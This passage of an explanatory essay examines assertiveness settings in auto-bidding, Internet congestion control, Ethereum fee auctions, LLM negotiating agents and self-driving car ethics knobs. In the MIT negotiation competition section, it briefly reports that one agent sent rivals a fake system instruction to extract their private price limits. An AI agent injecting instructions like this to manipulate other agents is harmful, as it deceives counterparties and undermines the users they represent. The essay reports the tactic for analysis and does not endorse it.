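In the budget example, the first advertiser's better outcome, three searches for 10, is also an equilibrium when it reports its true budget of 20, because adding search 4 would cost it almost 32. An honest report can therefore lead to either outcome, and the false report helps by ruling out the worse one.

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object to the standard used by Alimohammadi and colleagues because it requires the worst outcome of an honest report to be at least as good as the best outcome of any lie. In their alternative, a cautious advertiser compares reports by their worst outcomes, and an optimistic one compares them by their best.

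They proved that, by either comparison, second-price auctions give advertisers no reason to report a target cost below the true one. The proof covers any number of advertisers if agents can bid freely on each search, but only two advertisers if each agent has to bid a fixed fraction of value.

This is reassuring for target costs, but Liaw and Zhu did not cover budgets. In the budget example, even a cautious advertiser should lie, because reporting 10 guarantees three searches, while reporting honestly might win only two.

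*Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) treats the fraction of value that an agent bids as the bidder's strategic choice and finds that a stable set of choices does not always exist. When none exists, at least one bidder can always gain by changing its fraction. Such bidders could keep adjusting indefinitely, unlike the two firms, whose reports quickly settled at 0.4. Continual adjustment would not by itself be an arms race, since the fractions could go down as well as up.

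Advertisers may also find it hard to choose a profitable lie. The first advertiser would need to know its rival's budget and values for all four searches to know that it should report 10. It could instead experiment with reporting different budgets, but its rival might be doing the same, and neither could easily tell which change caused a better week. Large advertisers with many campaigns can run such tests more easily, so they may be the main ones to benefit, even though every customer can misstate its budget.

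## Queueing for Internet bandwidth and blockchain space

An advertiser needs to know a lot about its rivals to profit from lying, but a user on a shared Internet link can take more than an equal share just by opening more connections. On the Ethereum blockchain, a user can pay to move up the queue. Users have competed in these ways for years, and engineers eventually changed how each queue works so that most users gain little by trying to get ahead of others.

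### How a sender finds its speed

Data crosses the Internet in packets. When packets arrive at a link faster than it can carry them, the router stores them in a buffer and drops new arrivals once the buffer is full. A sender usually has no direct information about how much capacity is free, so it tests for it through *congestion control*. It gradually increases the number of packets in transit until one is lost, then cuts the number sharply and starts increasing it again.

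In Reno, the classic version of TCP congestion control, the sender increases the number of packets in flight by one each round trip and halves it after a loss. CUBIC, which *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) describes as the dominant algorithm on today's Internet, cuts the number only to 70 per cent. The rate of increase and the size of the cut together act as an assertiveness setting.

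Opening several connections has much the same effect as increasing the sending rate faster. Suppose ten users share a link, with one connection each, and each gets 10 per cent of the capacity. If one of them opens four connections, there are 13 in total, and that user gets 4/13 of the capacity, or about 31 per cent. If all ten open four, each gets 10 per cent again.

| The other nine users | Share with one connection | Share with four connections |
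|---|---|---|
| One connection each | 10% | 31% |
| Four connections each | 2.7% | 10% |

When everyone opens four connections, nobody gains any speed and more packets get lost. Suppose each connection suffers a loss whenever it has W packets in transit. Under Reno's rules, it then falls back to W/2 and needs W/2 round trips to recover, during which it sends about 3W²/8 packets. If W is 40 when each user has one connection, about one packet in 600 is lost. With four connections each, W is only 10, and about one in 38 is lost. The senders have to transmit the lost packets again.

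This is a prisoner's dilemma, since a user gets more speed from four connections than from one, whatever the others do. Users who want as much speed as possible would open four anyway, so among them it isn't an arms race. It could become one among users who need only a certain speed. Someone who needs 8 per cent of the link for a video call is content with one connection until a neighbour opens four, which cuts everyone else to 7.7 per cent. The caller then has a reason to open a second connection, which leaves the remaining eight users with even less.

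### What happens if every sender is selfish

*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), by Akella, Seshan and colleagues, examined what would happen if every sender adjusted how it raises and lowers its sending rate to get as much data through as possible. With the Reno version of TCP, and routers that drop packets only when the buffer is full, the Nash equilibria were reasonably efficient. With SACK, a newer version in which the receiver reports exactly which packets have arrived, they were very inefficient. They remained so even if routers used RED, which starts dropping some packets before the buffer is full.

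Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, restate the result for SACK. If a sender adds α packets per round trip and all its rivals together add A, its share of the link is

α / (A + α)

This always rises with α, so every sender has an incentive to raise its sending rate faster. A sender that can change only how far it backs off does best by not backing off at all. In equilibrium, senders would in effect switch congestion control off.

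The difference probably arises because Reno recovers badly from losing several packets at once and often stalls until a timer runs out, so an aggressive Reno sender harms itself a lot. SACK removed most of this penalty, which made the network better for any given level of aggression but also made aggression more attractive. Similarly, in the one-slot example, more users insisted when clashes were less harmful to them.

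Akella and colleagues also found that routers could restore efficiency with a simple mechanism based on an existing scheme, CHOKe. A router using CHOKe compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from its queue and drops both if they belong to the same connection. An arriving packet is therefore four times as likely to be dropped this way if its connection fills 40 per cent of the queue than if it fills 10 per cent. The router doesn't need to keep a record of every sender. A user could evade the scheme by splitting traffic across several connections.

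### BBR against CUBIC

Google introduced a different algorithm, BBR, in 2016. A BBR sender estimates the capacity available to it and the shortest round-trip time, and paces its packets to match. It regularly tests for spare capacity by sending 25 per cent faster for one round trip, then 25 per cent slower for the next. The first version largely ignores lost packets, so when a CUBIC sender on the same link slows down after a loss, a BBR sender can take the freed capacity.

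*Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) treats the choice between the two as a game among websites, which do most of the sending. Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify had all cited better throughput as a reason to adopt BBR. But a BBR sender limits its data in transit to roughly twice what would fill the link without a queue. Because of this cap, BBR connections as a group get only part of the link's capacity, and each gets less as their number grows.

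Suppose ten connections share a link, and those using BBR together get half its capacity. A single BBR connection then gets 50 per cent, and two get 25 per cent each. Five get 10 per cent each, the same as the five CUBIC connections. If a sixth website switched to BBR, it would get only 8.3 per cent, so nobody gains by switching either way.

The balance depends on the size of the router's buffer. The table shows the equilibria for 50 connections with equal round-trip times, calculated from the equations of Mishra and colleagues. The lower figure applies if all CUBIC connections back off together, and the higher one if they back off one at a time.

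| Buffer size, as a multiple of the data that fills the link | Connections that use BBR at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | 63–74% |
| 3 | 50–66% |
| 5 | 41–59% |
| 10 | 34–54% |

Mishra and colleagues checked their predictions by running every possible mix of 50 connections on test links. The equilibria were within the predicted range except when buffers were very deep. In another experiment, 30 connections had round-trip times of 10, 30 or 50 milliseconds. At equilibrium, the connections using CUBIC were always those with the shortest times, so BBR benefits distant users most.

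As in chicken, the aggressive choice becomes less attractive as more people make it. But here the mix of BBR and CUBIC slows nobody down, because the link stays full and each connection ends up with the share it would have had if all had used CUBIC. The mix may still make data wait longer in the queue. In a test with ten connections, the queueing delay fell noticeably only when all ten used BBR. Everyone might therefore have been better off if all had used BBR, but any one website could then have gained speed by going back to CUBIC.

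The prediction applies to large downloads that last long enough to reach a steady state. Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers, pointed out this limitation in an email discussion that Taht (2022) started about the paper, and said that including short transfers, such as web pages, changes the result.

### Did BBR stop spreading?

In a 2019 census of the 20,000 most popular websites, Mishra and Sun (2020) found BBR or a Google variant of it on 22 per cent of sites, which carried an estimated 40 per cent or more of Internet traffic. They predicted that some version of BBR would replace CUBIC.

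A second census in 2023 suggested otherwise. *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of websites from data centres in five parts of the world. CUBIC's share ranged from 35 per cent in São Paulo to 44 per cent in Mumbai. BBR was most common when measured from Ohio, but even there its share had fallen from 18 per cent in 2019 to 15.5 per cent. The 18 per cent appears to leave out the Google variant. The researchers took this fall as a sign that their 2022 prediction of a stable mix might be right.

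The evidence for that is fairly weak. Only about half of the websites were on both lists. Of these, 12 per cent had switched from BBR to CUBIC, and Cloudflare hosted about three quarters of those. The shift may therefore reflect one company's decision more than thousands of websites each noticing that BBR no longer gave them an advantage. Not all large senders choose the most aggressive option, either. Netflix, with almost 14 per cent of traffic, used a version of Reno.

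BBR has also changed. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the first version took more than its fair share of bandwidth when buffers were small and less when they were large. The second version, from 2019, reacts to packet losses and got less than its fair share when competing with a single CUBIC connection, whatever the buffer size. Existing models do not predict the third version's behavior well, and the paper cites recent work in which it tends to dominate CUBIC when buffers are small.

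Google can therefore make the algorithm gentler for everyone who installs the new version, but many do not install it. In the 2023 census, 86 per cent of the remeasured websites that had used the first version in 2019 were still using it.

### Why the Internet did not collapse

The Internet suffered a series of "congestion collapses" in 1986, which led engineers to develop the first congestion-control algorithm. In a collapse, links stay busy but carry mostly repeated packets, so little useful data arrives. Selfish tuning could in theory have brought the collapses back, especially as SACK spread, but it did not.

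One reason is that few people change the setting. The algorithm is part of the operating system, and Linux, which runs most web servers, uses CUBIC unless an administrator selects another algorithm. The choice is therefore made mostly by a few software makers and large websites, whose engineers have some reason to care whether the whole network works.

Christin and colleagues add that changing the software takes effort, while the gain shrinks as a link gets more crowded. If a thousand users share a link and one of them quadruples their aggressiveness, that user's share of the capacity rises from 0.1 to only 0.4 per cent. But that makes the user's downloads almost four times as fast. The argument applies only to people who would not think this speedup worth the effort, and a program that makes the change automatically removes the effort.

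The way routers share out capacity provides firmer protection. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* shows that the result of selfish sending depends crucially on how the network's switches serve their queues. With *fair queueing*, a router keeps separate queues and serves them in turn. A user who opens four connections still gets 10 per cent of the link if the router keeps one queue per user, but gets 31 per cent again if it keeps one per connection. Even with fair queueing, *Patterns of Congestion Collapse* (Kelly, Floyd and Shenker, 2003) showed that greedy senders can still cause high losses when other traffic arrives in bursts.

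*How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) argues that competition between congestion control algorithms (CCAs) now seldom decides how much capacity anyone gets. Internet providers commonly limit each customer to the speed they paid for and keep customers' traffic apart. Most transfers end before congestion control has much effect, and a video stream doesn't use more capacity than its picture quality requires.

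Brown and colleagues looked for competition in about 9,900 speed tests from June 2023. More than half had too few data points to analyse. Of the remaining 4,133, all but 35 had been held back at some point by the sending program or the receiver, or had probably run over a mobile network, where providers already separate users. This supports the hypothesis, but the analysis excluded even tests that something other than competition had held back only briefly. The researchers say that such data cannot settle the question.

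Competition can still matter inside a home, where several programs share one customer's connection. Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024) found in *Prudentia* that one popular file-sharing service left rival applications with as little as 16 per cent of their fair share on a moderately limited link. At home, the person whose video call freezes probably knows whoever started the download and can ask them to pause it.

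### Bidding for a place in a block

Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. They add transactions in batches called *blocks*. Each block can hold a limited amount of computation, measured in *gas*. Users offer a price per unit of gas, usually in gwei (billionths of ether, Ethereum's currency).

Most people do this through a wallet, a program that holds their keys and sends their transactions. Wallets typically offer a few levels of urgency. MetaMask, for example, has labelled its options "Low", "Market" and "Aggressive".

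Until August 2021, users competed in a first-price auction. The miners who assembled blocks generally took the highest offers, and each user paid what they had offered. Suppose a block has room for 100 transactions and 150 users want to get in. If all 150 switch to a more aggressive setting that doubles their offers, the same 100 get in and pay twice as much. Like the ten users who all opened four connections, they gain nothing, but here the extra money goes to the miners rather than being wasted.

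Bots competed much harder than people. If a currency's price differs between two exchanges on the blockchain, a bot can buy on one and sell on the other, but usually only the first to do so makes a profit. The bot therefore needs its transaction to come before its rivals' within the block, as well as to be included. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020) estimates that about 79 per cent of miners ordered transactions by the price offered for processing them. To get ahead of a known rival, a bot usually needed to offer only one wei more, a billionth of a gwei.

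Daian and colleagues modelled the resulting bidding wars in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) as *priority gas auctions*. Pending transactions were public, so a bot could see a rival's offer and raise its own until a miner completed the block. The losing transaction often still went into the block, where it failed and cost its owner part of the fee.

Suppose an opportunity is worth $100 and a loser pays 20 per cent of its last bid. A bot that has bid $95 and been outbid would lose $19 by giving up, but only $5 by raising its bid to $105 and winning. Its rival then faces the same choice, so the bids can rise above what the opportunity is worth. The result is an arms race that leaves both bots worse off than if they had stopped early.

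### A common price for most users

In August 2021, Ethereum adopted a reform called EIP-1559. For every transaction, users now pay a *base fee* per unit of gas, at a rate set by the software. The base fee rises by up to 12.5 per cent after a block that is more than half full and falls after one that is less than half full. Six completely full blocks in a row roughly double it. The system destroys the base fee, and users can add a tip for whoever assembles the block.

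Users no longer have to guess what others will offer. They enter the most they are willing to pay, and the transaction normally goes through if the base fee plus a small tip is below that limit. If the base fee is 20 gwei, the tip is 1 and the limit is 40, the user pays 21. Under the old rules, an offer of 40 would have cost 40. An aggressive wallet setting that mainly raises the limit therefore costs much less than it used to, but it also gives the user much less advantage, since most transactions with lower limits go through too.

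Destroying the base fee is important because if miners kept it, they could secretly refund some of it to favoured users, and the common price would become negotiable. Roughgarden's *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) formalises the reform and tests it against its stated goals. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) summarises the result: following the rules is the best strategy for users and miners as long as miners consider only the current block. Miners who plan further ahead might try to manipulate the base fee.

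*Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) reports Roughgarden's view that no fee mechanism can substantially lower fees, because the price reflects how many people want the space. He expected the reform to make fees and waiting times vary less, since blocks can temporarily grow when demand rises. If demand rises faster than the base fee can adjust, blocks reach their maximum size, and users have to outbid each other with tips until the base fee catches up.

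### The bots still compete

A common price determines which transactions get into a block but not their order, so bots still bid against each other through tips, or *priority fees*. On Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, transactions on currency exchanges made up a fifth of all transactions in June 2025 but accounted for 70 per cent of the priority fees. Ordinary traders bear some of this cost indirectly through worse prices.

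In July 2025, Base began running this auction, which sorts transactions by priority fee, every 200 milliseconds instead of every two seconds. Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, measured the effect on 3,032 trading bots. They compared the change in the bots' priority fees between June and August with the change at 8,053 addresses that were about as active but did not bid competitively. Relative to this group, the bots' fees fell by 0.187 gwei, or 59 per cent of their earlier level.

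The comparison group paid almost nothing to begin with, which weakens the comparison. If calmer markets had halved all priority fees, the bots' fees would have dropped a lot and the others' hardly at all, and the difference would have looked like an effect of the new rounds. However, prices were about equally volatile in both months, and the bots' fees dropped at the July launch instead of drifting down beforehand.

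Shorter rounds probably reduce bids because each round has less profit at stake. In a round of length B, a price typically moves by an amount proportional to √B, and the profit from trading on an outdated price grows with the square of the move. That profit is therefore proportional to B, so a round one tenth as long offers about one tenth as much. Sudden price jumps are an exception, since they are worth as much in a short round as in a long one. Anchuri and colleagues accordingly found that winning fees have a floor that hardly depends on round length, and they expect diminishing returns from rounds shorter than 200 milliseconds.

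Shorter rounds also give fast bots an advantage, because a high bid that arrives late goes into the next round. A bot lost to an earlier, lower bid in at most 2.7 per cent of contested opportunities, weighted by value, so speed seems to have replaced price only slightly so far. The share of all transactions on Base that failed rose from 7.8 to 11.4 per cent between June and August, but the researchers could not establish whether the shorter rounds caused this.

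Voters on Arbitrum One, another network built on Ethereum, voted in September 2026 to adopt a priority gas auction with rounds of 125 milliseconds, adjustable between 25 and 250. Anchuri and colleagues work for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, so they have an interest in how such auctions perform. Each bot on Arbitrum will still choose its own bids, but the voters will be able to change how much bots can gain by bidding high.

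## AI agents told to bargain hard

Trading bots on Ethereum bid only with numbers, but agents built on large language models can haggle in ordinary language, and their users can tell them to be friendly or ruthless. Tough instructions could move money from one user to another or prevent deals that would have benefited both. There were signs of both effects in a large competition between agents, but tough instructions had no clear effect in a small marketplace with real goods.

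### How two tough demands lose a deal

Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $60. These are their *reservation prices*, the worst prices at which each would still trade. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains always add up to $20.

At a price of $50, each gains $10. If the seller's agent holds out for $55 and the buyer's agent gives in, the seller gains $15 and the buyer $5, so hard bargaining has only shifted $5 from the buyer to the seller. But if the buyer's agent instead refuses to go above $45, the agents reach what negotiators call an *impasse*, and the users lose the $20 they would have gained between them.

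This is a game of chicken. Suppose people sometimes buy and sometimes sell, and a share p of them choose tough agents for both roles. Users with tough agents gain 15(1 − p) dollars on average, and users with moderate agents gain 10 − 5p. The two gains are equal when half of users choose tough agents. At that point, one negotiation in four ends without a deal, and everyone averages $7.50 instead of the $10 they would average if all agents were moderate.

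The loss depends on how much a tough agent demands. If it insists on d dollars more than an even split, the share of tough users at equilibrium is d/10, and the average gain is 10 − d²/10.

| Demand beyond an even split | Users who choose the tough setting | Negotiations that end in an impasse | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | a fifth | 4% | $9.60 |
| $5 | half | 25% | $7.50 |
| $8 | four fifths | 64% | $3.60 |

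A harsher setting attracts more users, partly because anyone who gives in to it gets so little that an impasse is hardly worse.

### A price limit is also a setting

Users can make an agent bargain harder by misstating their reservation price. If a seller who would accept $40 tells the agent never to go below $50, the agent will turn away a buyer who would pay $45. The reservation price a user enters is therefore an assertiveness setting, much like the false costs and values that users can give to bidding agents.

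Suppose the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $30 to $70, and the agents settle halfway between the two stated limits. In the average gains below, an impasse counts as zero.

| Minimum the seller states | Chance of a deal | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 (true) | 75% | $5.63 | $5.63 |
| $50 | 50% | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| $60 | 25% | $5.63 | $0.63 |

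When the seller states $50 instead of $40, the seller gains about $1.88 per negotiation and the buyer loses about $3.13. The $1.25 difference is the value of the deals that no longer happen.

A buyer's budget can also affect how hard an agent bargains. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, an article by an Australian law firm, describes research in which users with high budgets paid 10 per cent more on average for the same products. Their agents had instructions to get the best possible deal, but quickly accepted once the price came within budget. Some agents with low budgets, especially weaker agents, kept pressing for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, and the negotiation deadlocked.

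### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace the company ran for 69 employees in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's language model, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. One participant wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Another wrote, "negotiate hard and lowball at first."

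Each person's answers became instructions for their agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted goods, made offers and closed deals on Slack, an office messaging service, without consulting their owners.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, less capable model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that participants later handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

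In one negotiation, a seller's agent opened at about $75 for an old folding bicycle. The buyer's agent, whose owner had told it to talk like an exasperated cowboy, offered $55. They settled on $65, halfway between the two opening prices, so a higher asking price might have brought in more money regardless of tone.

To see whether tough instructions worked, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining. They made up about 41 per cent, according to dgallitelli, a blogger who draws on the study's technical appendix. Their goods were not significantly more likely to sell. Those that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to $0.95 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less either.

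Adjusting for asking prices may hide part of the effect of tough bargaining. Anthropic measured how much of the range between a seller's minimum and asking price the agent captured. Suppose two people sell identical lamps, both with a minimum of $40. One asks for $60 and gets $50, while the other asks for $100 and gets $70. Both agents captured half the range, so they score the same even though one got $20 more. But aggressive sellers may have asked for more because their items were worth more, in which case the adjustment is right. Assigning asking prices at random would show which explanation is correct.

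### The model against the instructions

The choice of model had clearer effects. In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

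Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions. But an effect may be real even if the result is not statistically significant, especially in a small sample. The table shows approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from Anthropic's estimates and p-values. Each interval covers the true effects that the data do not rule out by the usual standard.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on price | Approximate interval |
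|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller, allowing for asking price | $0.95 more | $0.80 less to $2.70 more |
| Aggressive buyer | $0.56 more | $3.30 less to $4.50 more |
| Opus seller instead of Haiku | $2.68 more | $0.30 to $5.10 more |
| Opus buyer instead of Haiku | $2.45 less | $0.50 to $4.40 less |

Aggressive instructions could therefore have earned sellers $2 more per item, or saved buyers $2, without the experiment detecting it. Such an effect would be almost as large as the estimated effect of using the better model.

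The evidence about the model's effect is also stronger than the evidence about bargaining style, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same person's results with Opus in one market and Haiku in another. Participants chose their own style and kept it in all four markets, so those who chose an aggressive style may have differed from the others in many other ways.

People with Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as Opus users rated theirs. Of 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three, but the sample is too small to rule out that some participants noticed a difference.

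Better prices for Opus users are a transfer from the other side of the deal. Their extra deals could be a gain for the whole market or sales taken from Haiku users. dgallitelli's figures imply 418 deals in the two all-Opus markets and 364 in the mixed ones, which suggests that better agents created some new deals. But the two all-Opus markets differed from each other by 46 deals, so this evidence is weak.

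### The MIT negotiation competition

A much larger experiment found that an agent's style does matter. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, describe a competition for which people around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In total, 278 people took part, 197 of them in the final round. Every agent used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences came from the instructions and chance. The final had three scenarios:

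- a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of a chair
- a landlord and a tenant negotiated a rental contract
- a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated terms of employment

The agents negotiated with each other about 120,000 times in the final and more than 180,000 times in the whole competition. In the chair scenario, an agent's score was the difference between the agreed price and its best alternative elsewhere, and an impasse scored zero. In the other two scenarios, agents could trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, and an impasse scored 500 points out of a possible 3,500.

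The researchers analysed *warmth* (being friendly and sympathetic) separately from *dominance* (pressing one's own interests). A language model scored each set of instructions for warmth from 0 to 100. Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in all types of negotiation. When they reached a deal, they claimed less value, while dominant agents claimed more. In the contract scenarios, warm agents still earned more overall because they had fewer impasses.

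Impasses can cancel out the gains from better terms. Suppose a moderate agent closes 90 per cent of its negotiations and gains $10 from each deal, for an average of $9 per negotiation. A tough agent that gains $14 per deal does better only if it closes more than 64 per cent of its negotiations.

One agent in the competition, "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as it could. It reached deals and claimed a lot of value for itself.

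Warmth and dominance are therefore separate traits, and a single control from "friendly" to "tough" would force users to give up one for the other. Similarly, a car's dial from "calm" to "assertive" controls both how small a gap the car takes and how readily it makes room.

Another successful agent tricked its opponents into revealing their private limits. It sent them what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their final one. The agent was among the best at claiming value, but ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left. This trick gives users another reason to enter a false limit. A seller whose true minimum is $40 may get little more than that if their agent reveals it. If they enter $50 instead, they will get at least $50 or no deal.

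The competition does not fully establish that warmth caused the better results, because participants wrote their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may also have written better ones. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and newer agents may respond differently to rudeness. Curhan, one of the researchers, adds in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and needs a deal. Tough bargaining would then cause fewer impasses but take more from people already in a weak position.

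Impasses in Project Deal may have done sellers little harm for the opposite reason. A seller whose agent scared off one colleague could still sell to another in the same Slack channel, which may be why aggressive sellers did not sell noticeably less.

### How people shape their agents

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, asked participants to write one strategy for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling one. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two sides together gained $4,000 if they agreed and nothing if they didn't. Participants earned more if their agents captured more of the $4,000, and they could test their instructions in simulations as often as they liked.

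Many agents split the gain evenly, and many others ended up with nothing. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the results were at least as spread out as when people negotiated with each other directly. Differences between users should have mostly disappeared if every agent had optimised in the same way. The agents did not know who had written their instructions, but participants' personal characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17 per cent of the variation in results. The text of the instructions, converted into numbers, explained 63 per cent.

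In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions had no clear effect. One likely reason is that Imas and colleagues' participants wrote a full strategy, with money at stake, and could revise it after seeing how it performed, while Project Deal's participants described a style in a short interview. An instruction like "negotiate hard" doesn't specify what to offer first, how fast to concede or when to leave, and those choices probably matter more than tone.

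The evidence on whether better models bargain better also conflicts. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, and *LLM Rationalis?*, which compares four leading models with people, found that bargaining ability did not improve with better models. Anthropic, however, considers its own results similar to those of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which examined agents that negotiate over consumer products. Detailed instructions might partly make up for a weaker model's shortcomings, which would explain some of the disagreement.

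### When both sides are tough

These results do not directly show what happens when two tough agents meet. The MIT competition paired every agent with every other, but the main analysis related each agent's results only to its own style. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) write that researchers have lacked a way to systematically vary both sides' personalities. They propose testing agents at every combination of warmth and dominance.

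They also cite a psychological theory that people tend to respond to dominance with submission and to warmth with warmth. If AI agents followed the same pattern, a dominant agent would make its opponent more willing to concede, and two dominant agents might reach more deals than the lamp example suggests. But an agent with a fixed price limit cannot concede beyond it.

*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) describes an experiment that sets the buyer's and the seller's emotions separately. The buyer doesn't know the seller's wholesale cost, and the seller doesn't know the buyer's budget. The experiment comes close to the test Vaccaro and Curhan propose, but it varies emotion, and an angry agent does not necessarily demand a better price.

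A direct test would put moderate and tough agents in both roles and compare the total gains in all four combinations. If toughness only moves money from one side to the other, the totals will be equal, but if it makes deals fail, the total will probably be lowest when both agents are tough. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) offers a finer measure for supply contracts by comparing agents with theoretically ideal bargainers. This helps to separate value an agent gives to the other side from value it destroys, for example through delay.

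A rejected offer can delay a deal without preventing it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and specially built statistical agents in multiplayer bargaining games. The statistical agents made aggressive offers that others often rejected, but they still earned the most. Bargaining hard may therefore work when an agent can make another offer after a rejection, and fail when it refuses to change its first demand.

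In the lamp example, the share of tough users settles at half only if users ease off when toughness loses them deals. Real users may not notice these losses. Participants in Project Deal rated their deals about equally fair whichever model had made them, even though the weaker model got worse prices, and a lost sale is harder to notice than a poor price. Someone whose tough agent gets $55 for a lamp may remember the extra $5 but never learn that a buyer left.

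## Proposals for who should hold the setting

Users often cannot tell how much an aggressive setting harms other people, or even themselves, so it is not obvious that they should control it. Writers on automated cars have made four main proposals: let users choose within the law, impose one setting on everybody, require a minimum level of safety and let users choose the rest, or make drivers pay those who give way to them.

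Much of this debate began with unavoidable crashes. If a car must hit either a pedestrian or a wall, somebody has to decide beforehand whose safety comes first. These cases come from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley from several people towards one. Hölzer (2025) notes in *Enter Technico* that the literature still concentrates on such cases.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that trolley cases are a good guide, partly because a car that could still control whom it hits could probably avoid the collision. Himmelreich recommends paying more attention to ordinary situations such as crossings and left turns. One person's driving style makes little difference in these situations, but programming a style into a whole fleet has an effect like that of a public policy.

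Some proposals concern everyday driving. Vanian (2019), in *Why Self-Driving Cars Need ‘Morality’ Settings*, reports that Omoju Miller, an engineer at GitHub, recommended a setting that lets owners choose whether their car speeds and passes others or keeps to the limit. Arguments about crashes may not apply to such a setting, since the other driver usually loses only a few seconds.

### User choice within the law

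In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar imagines a car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar argues that this dilemma has no correct answer that an engineer could build into every car. He compares it to an end-of-life decision in a hospital, where doctors may advise a patient but may not impose a treatment. In his view, a carmaker that decides for the passenger is paternalistic, like a doctor who imposes a treatment.

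An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) applies this idea to devices in general. A device that carries out a moral decision acts as a proxy for whoever set it, so designers should explain what each setting implies and have users choose explicitly. This might also discourage selfish choices, since people in the die-roll experiments cheated far less when they had to spell out what the machine should do.

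The comparison with medicine is weaker for everyday driving, because refusing chemotherapy mostly affects the patient's own life, while taking a gap in traffic delays another driver. Millar also accepts that some choices are too minor to require the user's input, and the choice between a calm and a hurried lane change is probably one of them. A better reason to let users choose is that only they know how late they are.

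Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, examine what user choice could mean in law. Their knob has altruistic, impartial and egoistic modes. A finer version lets the passenger assign a weight of x to their own life and 1 − x to other people's. The car multiplies each weight by the corresponding chance of death and picks the option with the lower result.

Suppose swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 70 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. An impartial car swerves. With the knob at 0.6, the car multiplies the passenger's risk by 0.6 and the pedestrian's by 0.4. Swerving then counts as 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course as 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the car stays on course.

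The knob also changes who is legally responsible for the outcome. Drivers who save their own lives in an emergency they did not cause can often plead necessity. A programmer is in no danger, so often could not easily use that defence. If the passenger sets the knob, the person choosing is one whose life is at stake, and the defence may apply again. The passenger might still have to pay damages, and Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings.

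Contissa and colleagues also want the law to limit how selfish the setting can be. At a setting of 0.95, the car would do something certain to kill a pedestrian if that spared its passenger a 10 per cent risk of death. They doubt that this would be legal and leave the exact limit to each country.

The knob's arithmetic also works for time. Suppose cutting in saves the user 3 seconds and delays other drivers by a total of 5 seconds. At a setting of 0.6, the user's gain counts as 1.8 (0.6 × 3) and the others' loss as 2.0 (0.4 × 5), so the car waits. At 0.7, the figures are 2.1 and 1.5, so it cuts in. The MOBIL lane-changing rule makes the same trade-off, and a knob setting of 0.7 corresponds to a MOBIL politeness factor of about 0.43.

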